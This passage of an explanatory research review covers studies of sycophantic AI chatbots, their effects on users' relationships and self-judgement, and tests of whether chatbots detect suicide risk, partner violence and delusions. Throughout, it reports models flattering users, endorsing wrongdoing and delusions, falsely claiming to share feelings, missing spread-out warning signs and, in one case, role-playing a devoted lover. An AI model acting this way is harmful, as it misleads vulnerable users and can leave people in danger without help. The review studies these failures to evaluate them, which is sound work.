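| Informational (advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People mainly looked to friends and family for understanding and recognition. The sycophantic system gave them noticeably more of both than the neutral one, but didn't seem any more informative. Nobody tested whether it understood their situations better, but both systems ran on the same model, so better comprehension probably doesn't explain the difference.

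### Friends and family afterwards

If a chatbot makes people feel understood without effort, they might come to expect that explaining themselves to a friend will be hard work. In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to about their situation, discussed the situation with the sycophantic or neutral system, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic system expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26).

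These effects are small. A *d* of 0.18 means that if someone picked one participant at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic system would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Participants also only imagined the conversations with friends, and a person who expects to have to explain a lot may call anyway and find that the friend understands at once. The feeling of having talked enough is probably the more important result, because people who have it are less likely to raise the problem with someone who might notice what the chatbot missed.

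In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three systems or to no chatbot. They recruited participants to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The chatbot users were meant to have 12 conversations, on topics they picked from a list of 16, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Every topic involved something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, so the study tested validation where it was most likely to do harm.

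Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask close friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis to examine why the sycophantic system made people want the AI's advice more. They multiplied the system's effect on feeling understood by the AI by how strongly that feeling was associated with wanting its advice among people who used the same system. The product was 0.22 points, or 59% of the 0.37-point increase. Perceived helpfulness accounted for 48% and positive mood for 34%. These shares total more than 100%, so they must overlap, presumably because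 people who felt understood also found the conversation helpful and pleasant.

The first estimate comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation. People who already liked the idea of relying on a chatbot may have been more likely to feel understood by it. Feeling understood could plausibly explain the shift, but the 59% doesn't measure a causal effect.

The most worrying result was that people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13. The difference in satisfaction was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for this gap. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference on its own.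 The researchers interpret this to mean that people compare their friends with the chatbot, and become less satisfied with their friends as the gap narrows.

That may be right, but the gap is a doubtful mediator because one of the two ratings it compares is how well understood people feel by others. Someone who had a bad week with their friends will probably report both a smaller gap and less satisfaction, whatever the chatbot did. This could also explain why the gap predicted satisfaction when the rating of the AI alone did not. Also, both groups used a chatbot, so neutral conversations may have made people slightly more satisfied, rather than sycophantic ones making them less so.

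The 0.56 means that even a chatbot without affirming language made people feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, and sycophancy added to that feeling.

Several possible harms did not appear. People in the sycophantic group spent about as much time with others as those in the neutral group (*d* = −0.03), felt about as well understood by other people (−0.08) and scored about the same on intellectual humility (0.01). They weren't significantly more likely to think themselves better than the average person. People felt better after sycophantic conversations than after the others, but this did not lead to a lasting difference in emotional well-being between the groups.

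Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling rose fastest in the sycophantic group, even though the system remembered nothing between conversations. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then held steady, while mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. These results show that small changes can begin quickly, but three weeks is much too short to show what they lead to.

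Everyday use could make the effects larger or smaller. People who tire of a flattering chatbot can stop using it, whereas the study paid participants a bonus for finishing. People who like it can talk to it every night, and many current systems remember their users. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. This is true if the effects last, and testing whether they do would take a trial of a year or more that also followed people after they stopped using the chatbot.

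The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, which suggests they are fairly general. But the participants were ordinary adults discussing set topics, so the results are weak evidence about people in crisis.

### How much validation people want

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three systems, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it "understood me best", but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

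None of the three systems was designed to acknowledge a person's feelings and then weigh both sides. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, covered more of the range. They had 501 people read about personal conflicts and 502 read about conflicts at work, each followed by AI replies at five levels:

| Level | How the reply treats the user's view |
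|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises it |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Supports it to a limited, socially appropriate extent |
| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side, with praise |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Fully endorses and glorifies it |

Trust in the AI and its perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell for the two sycophantic levels. Perceived warmth was also highest for affirmative replies in most conditions. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where perceived warmth rose again at the most extreme level. Someone hurt by a friend may welcome support even when it is obviously excessive.

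Despite the apparent contradiction, this result could be consistent with the choice study. People who like moderate validation best might still choose a lot of it when the only alternatives are none and some opposition. The sycophantic system in the choice study also had the same tone as the others, while the replies at Yu and Rau's highest levels were effusive. And Yu and Rau's participants rated replies to written scenarios, where flattery is probably easier to spot than in a conversation about one's own life.

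Yu and Rau also developed a six-item scale of perceived sycophancy. On one item, people judge whether the AI would have agreed "even if my actions were clearly in the wrong", and so, in effect, whether its reply is any evidence that they were right. Scores rose sharply from the affirmative to the sycophantic level, so people can recognise over-validation when it is blatant. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write both the scenarios and the replies, and people might miss subtler flattery.

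### Being told that you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged that the poster behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

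One Reddit user hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

In a third set of prompts, which described harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47% among replies that took a clear side. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed about a tenth of them.

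Most of these models have since been replaced. Yu and Rau had ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond to 20 real conflicts and then rate the replies for sycophancy. The average scores were mostly low to moderate but varied considerably between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest. Scores were higher for personal conflicts than for conflicts at work. They depend on how well language models recognise sycophancy, including their own. Analyses of real conversations also find sycophancy, most often in relationship advice.

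Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or nonsycophantic model. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

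| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people arrived with views of their own. But a one-point effect on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation about a real event. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received nonsycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it about 13% higher.

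Neither the style nor the label changed these judgements. A warm, informal reply was no more persuasive than a machine-like one. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. The earlier experiments left open whether the AI label makes people more careful about what a reply says. In this experiment, the label lowered people's opinion of the adviser but didn't make them more careful about the advice.

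In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that the experiments establish a causal link but questioned the comparison with humans. Meng's main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), was that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave in real relationships, where they are sycophantic too. Meng also warned that making chatbots less sycophantic could make them seem less empathic.

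Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that people often see it as a neutral outsider. Their argument seems stronger than Meng's. People know that a friend is on their side and can allow for it, whereas participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Those who thought their adviser was objective were also swayed more. Meng's objection also applies only to the claim that models are more sycophantic than people. The experiments compared two kinds of reply, so their results don't depend on how a friend would have answered.

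More seriously, the experiments had no neutral condition. The nonsycophantic replies expressed disapproval of what the person had done, so the results can't show whether endorsement made people less willing to apologise or disapproval made them more willing.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this in an additional study with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic system blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral system did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic system felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging system, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Both results fit the idea that disapproval caused much of what Cheng and colleagues found.

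They don't prove it, partly because the two teams measured different things. A man can accept that his sister did nothing wrong and still see no reason to apologise to her. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval. If that happened in the blame study, both groups felt approved of and had little reason to differ. An experiment could settle this by comparing endorsing, neutral and disapproving replies with no reply at all, and measuring both blame and willingness to apologise. If disapproval matters most, a chatbot that only stops flattering people won't do much to help them mend their quarrels.

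### Validating a feeling while questioning its cause

Li and Shih separated validation from agreement in an experiment on anger, reported in *Managing Anger*. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to recall something at work that had made them angry and discuss it with GPT-4o. The chatbot always used reappraisal, for example by suggesting that a rude colleague may have troubles of their own. In half the conditions, it also named the person's emotion in each reply, said that the emotion was valid and claimed to share it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was Emily Carter, an invented expert with a fake LinkedIn profile.

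| Partner and method | Perceived success in regulating anger (out of 7) | Change in anger (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| AI label, reappraisal only | 3.44 | −0.92 |
| AI label, with validation | 3.82 | −1.18 |
| Human label, reappraisal only | 4.03 | −1.24 |
| Human label, with validation | 4.30 | −1.49 |

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation made the conversation seem more successful and reduced anger a little further (*d* of about 0.2 for each). It did not significantly reduce negative feelings overall or make people more eager to continue. Believing the partner was human helped slightly more than validation did.

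The effects are small, but they came from a chatbot that validated people's anger while questioning the belief behind it. However, the chatbot was also instructed to say things like "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well", so the benefit may have come partly from its false claim to share the person's feelings.

Less anger is not always better, because anger can move people to confront injustice, as Li and Shih note. If a woman is angry because her manager harasses her, suggesting that he may have personal problems misreads her situation, and validation could make her more willing to accept the suggestion. The study did not check whether the reappraisals were reasonable. It also had no group that simply waited, so writing the event down or the passing of time may have contributed to the overall fall in anger, from 5.31 to 4.10.

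There is less evidence that empathy changes what people do over weeks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three WhatsApp coaches to help inactive people exercise more. One had instructions not to show empathy, and one kept GPT-4o's default level of empathy. The third looked for cues such as self-criticism and responded to them as health professionals do. Participants used all three in rotation over six weeks.

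Participants struggled to tell the coaches apart, and their average step counts, intentions and confidence did not differ significantly between them. Their intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could did grow faster with the most empathic coach than with the unempathic one, by 0.011 points a day on five-point scales, which would come to nearly half a point over six weeks. But only 13 of the original 33 participants supplied usable data, and the study tested so many outcomes that these two results, both just under the usual significance threshold (p = 0.031 and 0.047), could easily be due to chance. Not all of the 106 people who filled in the recruitment survey wanted an empathic coach, and preferences leaned towards a more direct one.

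### Warmth and displays of thought

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, varied how warm a chatbot was rather than how much it agreed with users. In their first experiment, 163 people chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked with a warm, factual or default version. People felt closer to the warm version and found it more empathic. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that the default version did about as well as the factual one.

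In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or the kind of personal questions that psychologists use to bring strangers closer. The personal questions led people to disclose more. Those who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. Reis and Shaver described the same sequence between people. The depth of the questions increased closeness only indirectly, and it mattered less than the chatbot's tone.

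Most participants were young Italian adults. Each had one short chat, so the experiments show how a connection can start but not whether it lasts. These experiments and the results of Cheng and colleagues together suggest that warmth mainly affects how people feel about a chatbot, while agreement affects how they see their own conduct. Warmth and agreement may be harder to separate outside the laboratory, because earlier work by three members of Ibrahim's team found that training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic.

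People can feel better understood because of text that has no effect on the chatbot's reply. *Watching AI Think* reports an experiment in which 234 people each described two problems to a chatbot and received a short suggestion for each. The model generated the suggestions from the same prompt in every condition. Some participants first saw five seconds of "thinking", a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions that GPT-4o had written separately. When this text included a promise of expert guidance, the average score for understanding and trust was 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 when no text appeared. The emotionally supportive version instead raised scores for emotional responsiveness, from 35.2 to 49.1.

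One participant who saw the supportive version felt the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances". Others found it patronizing or fake. Another liked the basic suggestion but was disappointed by its lack of depth, because the "thinking" had led them to expect a more personal answer.

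## Tests of whether systems notice distress

Most participants in these experiments were safe, so a chatbot that missed every sign of danger could have scored as well as one that noticed them all. Researchers can't ethically test *distress detection*, a system's ability to recognise that a user is in danger or acute suffering, by leaving people in that state with a chatbot. Instead, they write messages for imaginary users, have a second language model play the user, or give old conversations to new models.

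### What an adequate response involves

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* that a clinically adequate reply to someone who may be suicidal must recognise the risk, find out whether the danger is immediate, and direct the person to help outside the chatbot. They separately score whether the reply correctly judges how soon the person needs that help. Moving from ordinary conversation to this kind of safety response is called *escalation*.

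The same steps apply to other dangers, and a kind reply can still fail at any step. Suppose the hospital cleaner comes back a week later and types, "He'd been drinking again. I slept in the bathroom with the door locked." The replies in the table are invented.

| Step | What it requires | A kind reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | Recognising that she may be in danger | "What a horrible night. No wonder you're exhausted." |
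| Ask about immediate danger | Finding out whether he has hurt her and whether she is safe now | "That must be so frightening. I'm always here if you want to talk." |
| Judge the urgency | Seeing that she needs help tonight, after she answers that he is outside the door | "Thank you for trusting me. A counsellor could help you think through your options." |
| Escalate | Directing her to people who can protect her | "You're in real danger, and you don't deserve this. I'll stay with you tonight." |

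Someone rating all four replies for empathy might give them high marks. The last may do the most harm, because it sounds like help but doesn't put her in touch with anyone. Liu and colleagues count it as a major safety error when a reply presents more conversation with the chatbot as adequate crisis care.

Distress is especially hard to notice when no single sentence is alarming. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts including one in which a user mentions having just lost a job and then asks a factual question. Many people might ask the question out of curiosity, but someone planning suicide might ask it too, so the chatbot should check on the user when it follows news of a job loss. A chatbot that expresses sympathy about the job and then answers the question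 may have given a suicidal person dangerous information. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, reports that chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect prompts like this one at least 20% of the time. The systems tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Recognising danger when asked to look

Language models can recognise danger in an account of someone's life, including the kind the cleaner is in, when researchers ask them to. For *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026), Vowels, Vohra and colleagues surveyed 180 people in September and October 2024 about a past experience of suicidality or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. They turned the answers into anonymous case descriptions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identify the type of risk and its severity. They compared the models'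 severity ratings with each participant's own rating of the highest risk they had faced.

Both models identified the type of risk with high accuracy, and their severity ratings agreed substantially with the participants'. They did worse on suicidality than on partner violence or substance misuse. In a second study, participants read what the models had written about cases based on the participants' own accounts, and most judged it accurate, empathic and clinically useful. So when a system has correctly recognised a danger, its writing can also come across as understanding.

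The third study used three models, all running on GPT-4o. A therapy chatbot called Amanda held simulated conversations, a second model watched them for signs of risk, and a third carried out a structured assessment when the second found any. The system completed a full assessment most of the time and kept its therapeutic tone. In earlier research cited by Vowels and colleagues, Amanda had identified risk in only a minority of the cases where a human coder did. The two studies used different conversations, so comparing them can't show how much the extra models helped, but the contrast suggests that it is worth using a separate model to look for risk.

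Risk was easier to detect in the case descriptions than in a chat because the descriptions included facts the survey had asked about, and the models were told to assess risk. The cleaner's first message contained neither the relevant facts nor a request to look for danger. Everyone surveyed had lived through one of the three risks, so the first study provides little evidence of how often the models would raise a false alarm.

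Models also seem to be poor judges of one another's replies to people in crisis. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots read statements from imaginary suicidal patients and rated several possible replies. The chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating, even ones that suicide experts considered inappropriate. This is a problem for the field because many tests of chatbots use a language model for scoring.

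### Warning signs spread over several messages

People often reveal gradually that they are suicidal. Liu and colleagues wrote 12 sequences of five user messages to test how well chatbots follow such a disclosure. In eight, the user moved from vague distress to acute suicide risk. Four of these became steadily more explicit, while the others relied on hints, farewells, or denials that didn't fit the rest of the messages. In the other four sequences, the user was severely distressed but not suicidal.

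Between 20 July and 5 August 2026, the researchers entered the messages into the consumer versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao (Seed2.1), a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They presented each sequence in three ways:

- **Alone.** Each message went into a new conversation, without the earlier ones.
- **Combined.** Each prompt contained all the user's messages so far, with an instruction to consider all of them.
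- **Ongoing.** The messages followed one another in a single conversation, with the chatbot's replies in between, as in ordinary use.

Three experts had decided beforehand how serious the risk was at each message and set the latest point at which a reply had to recommend outside help. Two trained raters, who didn't know which system had written a reply, scored how well it recognised the risk, asked about safety, judged the urgency and directed the user to help. The main outcome was whether a system recommended suitable help in time and without a major safety error.

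| Outcome | Alone | Combined | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable help recommended in time | 41.7% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Recognised possible suicide or self-harm risk (messages 3–5) | 65.3% | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Asked directly about safety (messages 3–4) | 47.9% | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| Treated the risk as less urgent than it was (messages 3–5) | 38.9% | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Saw suicide risk where there was none (distress-only sequences) | 11.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

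Each column in the first row covers 24 cases (eight sequences and three systems). On average, having the whole conversation rather than only the latest message improved the systems' results by only two cases. By the third message, which contained the first clinically meaningful warning sign, they had recommended suitable help in 11 of the 24 combined cases but only one of the ongoing conversations. At the fifth message, when the risk was acute, they did so in only 13 of the 24 ongoing conversations.

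The average hides a large difference between products. The published totals imply that in ongoing conversations ChatGPT recommended suitable help in time in at least six of the eight sequences, Gemini in three to five, and Doubao in at most one. Doubao did so in at least seven when it received the same messages combined. Eight sequences are too few for a reliable ranking, and testing in English may have put Doubao at a disadvantage. But ChatGPT's result shows that chatbots don't have to miss warnings in an ordinary conversation.

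It is unclear why Gemini and Doubao did worse in conversation. Their early, reassuring replies may have made later ones reassuring too. But the combined prompt put all the evidence in one place and told the system to consider it, a strong hint that something in it mattered. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding the same instruction to an ongoing conversation.

Greater sensitivity may also cause more false alarms. The combined prompts led to more of them, although the differences were inconclusive. A grieving person who gets a crisis message may feel that the chatbot has stopped listening, and may say less afterwards.

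Because the user's messages were fixed, the test may also undervalue good questions, which the next scripted message ignored.

Missed hints are particularly worrying with teenagers, because they often disclose risk indirectly and a little at a time. Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, an American support service, report that chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements from simulated young users but still struggle when warning signs are spread over several messages. In one study they review, a fictional girl told chatbots that she wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea.

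Companion chatbots, which developers design for emotional connection, generally did worse in these tests than general-purpose ones. Zuromski and colleagues suspect that young people who feel understood by a chatbot may think they are getting enough help and put off telling an adult. Nobody has yet followed young users over time to find out. None of the studies they review looked at real conversations between young people and chatbots, so it isn't known how closely the test scripts resemble what teenagers write.

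### Empathy scores and crisis detection

The invented replies to the cleaner suggest that empathy and crisis detection do not always go together, and one study scored both in the same conversations. After OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, many users protested that its successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios of ten messages each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and attachment to an AI. Running every scenario five times on each model produced 2,100 replies.

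| Average score (out of 10) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy score covered attunement to the user's emotions, validation, and reflecting feelings back, so it comes close to measuring mirroring and emotional validation. It didn't differ significantly between the models (p = 0.115), but the newer models were better at detecting crises. They scored lower on advice safety because they more often gave advice better left to a professional.

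Replies scored 10 for crisis detection while there was no crisis to detect, so averages understate the gap. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of its five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another scenario, where a lonely retired person gradually comes to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message. Across the scenarios, detection scores dipped in the middle of the conversations but empathy scores stayed level, so a user judging the chatbot by how well it seemed to follow their feelings would probably not have noticed the change.

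Keeman and Keeman rated every reply with EmpathyC, an automated platform owned by Keido Labs, a company that Michael Keeman founded. EmpathyC uses a language model as the judge, and they had no human ratings to compare with its scores. If the model overrates warm wording, as chatbots did in the research on replies to suicidal patients, high empathy scores may reflect little more than warm wording. The model did separate empathy from detection, though, which it wouldn't have done if it responded only to warmth.

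The finding of equal empathy is also limited, because all three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences. In the eight mental health scenarios alone, the newer models scored slightly but significantly higher (p = 0.023). The study therefore found no sign that empathy declined, but a test on which all the models score well could easily miss something that users valued.

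*Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* (Cheng, 2026) appears to offer a similar contrast. Chinese university students either talked for 10 to 15 minutes with a GPT-based chatbot or completed a task without one (388 gave valid answers). The chatbot had instructions to validate emotions, reflect them back and ask open questions. Afterwards, its users reported a much stronger "counselling alliance", which includes feeling understood, than the control group did (*d* = 1.34). The score for recognising high-risk cases was only slightly higher, at 0.67 against 0.65 (*d* = 0.23). The abstract presents these scores as results for the chatbot's ability to recognise risk.

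According to the methods section, however, the students judged the high-risk cases. The experiment therefore measured whether a supportive conversation makes people better at spotting danger in someone else's story, not whether the chatbot would have spotted it. The alliance scores are also doubtful. The averages were 5.42 and 4.63, but Cheng describes a five-point scale, on which 5.42 is impossible. The control group also had no conversation partner to feel allied with. The study adds almost nothing to the evidence on distress detection, although a reader of the abstract could easily think otherwise.

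### Programming access and the chat window

Keeman and Keeman accessed the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send messages directly to a model. The protesters had used ChatGPT, where the company can add its own instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked how much this difference matters by testing ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat product in October 2025. OpenAI had provided the two API versions so that researchers could evaluate the models behind the chat product.

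Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user who was drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, starting from 14 opening messages. Research assistants copied every message by hand into and out of the chat window when the test used one. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for protective behaviour, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help.

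ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat window than through the API. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the chat window is always safer. GPT-4o's failures in Keeman and Keeman's scenarios may not match what ChatGPT users experienced, although the audit concerned delusions more than crises.

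In the chat window, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. The two referred users to help about equally often overall, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, even though the user's beliefs persisted. ChatGPT-5's referrals became more frequent as the conversation went on, peaking near the end. ChatGPT-5's pattern is clearly better, but a simple count of referrals would not show the difference. ChatGPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of flattery per turn.

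The results also went out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests with an earlier benchmark that had used the same opening messages in mid-August 2025. In the earlier benchmark, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour, but by early October the ratio for the model with the same name had about reversed. The exact ratios are uncertain because each version was tested in only 14 conversations and graders agreed only moderately on the scores for a given turn. Still, such a large reversal means that a safety score should be reported with the test date and how the model was accessed, as well as the model's name.

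### Replaying real conversations

Scripts and simulated users may not resemble people in real trouble, so *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) starts from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. These transcripts are part of the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The test replays the conversations to a different model in four steps.

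1. The researchers cut the transcripts into extracts of up to 20 messages.
2. The model being tested receives an extract up to one of the user's messages, including what the original chatbot had said, and writes the next reply.
3. A judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.
4. The researchers discard the reply and move on to the user's next message, with the original transcript unchanged.

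Every model receives the same real messages. The test used 589 extracts, and the results appeared in August 2026. The table shows how often some of the models displayed three of the 16 behaviours.

| Model | Affirmed the user | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 12.3% | 47.4% |
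| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbot replies | 97.9% | 85.4% | 28.0% |

For each column, the researchers chose a different set of extracts in which the original chatbot had shown that behaviour, so the original replies look worse than typical ones. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it endorsed delusions far less often when the researchers ran it again. The fairest comparisons are between the retested models. GPT-5.4 affirmed users in most of its replies but hardly ever endorsed a delusion.

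A model can also mirror someone's feelings and check for danger in the same reply. In one extract, a user raged at the chatbot and called it the devil. GPT-5.4 replied that the user sounded "deeply hurt, angry, and betrayed", asked what had happened, and said it wanted to check on the user's safety. Before one of its replies, Qwen3.5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense". It then treated the conversation as a story and answered as a devoted lover, which made things worse even though it had recognized the problem.

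The self-harm figures need careful reading because they count every reply in 40 extracts from only six people, and not every reply necessarily called for a warning. The judge, GPT-5.1, is also imperfect. It agreed with the majority of human raters about 80% of the time on earlier test items. Moore and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically safe.

To test whether a longer conversation changes the replies, the researchers also added earlier messages from the same transcript before the extract. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4, the model used in these experiments, failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the extract alone and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Both versions included the same alarming messages from the user.

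One explanation is that the model imitates the earlier replies, which came from a chatbot that had often gone along with the user. Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with a fall of about 4 percentage points in discouraging harm to oneself or others, and a rise of about 4 points in delusional content. Part of the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may instead reflect differences between users, because only people who had talked to a chatbot at length had transcripts with 350 earlier messages.

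If chatbots' replies do become less protective as conversations get longer, short tests have a serious weakness. Most of the research that Zuromski and colleagues review used a single message, and Liu and colleagues used five. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot may well keep talking to it for months, long enough for the effect to appear.

Replaying a conversation can make a model look worse or better than it would be in use. The conversation might never have gone so far if the model had written all the replies itself, and, as with Liu and colleagues' scripts, the user's messages are fixed, so a good question from the model gets no answer. The test also leaves out the memory that many products keep between conversations, which could strengthen a delusion or bring up a danger the user mentioned weeks ago.

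## Chat logs from deployed systems

Unlike scripts and replays, logs of real conversations show users responding to what the chatbot said to them, on topics no researcher chose. But a log contains only what the two sides wrote. The hospital cleaner's log would show an upset message, a kind reply and a thank-you, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the chatbot had missed what frightened her.

Companies hold most of these logs, so outside researchers usually depend on users who share their own. The evidence therefore comes either from users who have a reason to complain or from the companies themselves, which have an interest in defending their products.

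### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the source of DelusionEval's transcripts, draws on logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University collected the logs through a public survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with such experiences. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and nearly a third of the messages come from one person's logs. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

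The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots might do in a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then read every message along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm required at least 9.

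To check the model, team members labelled 560 messages, with three people reading each one. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.566, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.613). But the model tended to report too many matches. In the randomly chosen half of the sample, it reported 49, while the human majority reported only 25.

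*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that 36.3% of chatbot messages contained a reflective summary, which restates what the user said to show understanding. The true rate could be much lower, because the human majority accepted only three of the nine checked messages that the model had marked this way, although nine messages are too few to correct the figure. The model was more reliable on positive affirmation, which it found in 65% of chatbot messages, and the majority accepted 15 of the 18 checked messages it had marked.

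The researchers count reflective summaries as sycophancy, so the more than 70% of chatbot messages they classed as sycophantic include some that only paraphrased the user. They were more concerned that chatbots often restated a user's idea, extended it and then told the user how important it was. One user recalled a discussion about whether an AI that can't feel stillness could be sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Users have little reason to object to a restatement that makes their idea sound better than it was, though they might well correct a plain one that was wrong.

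### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

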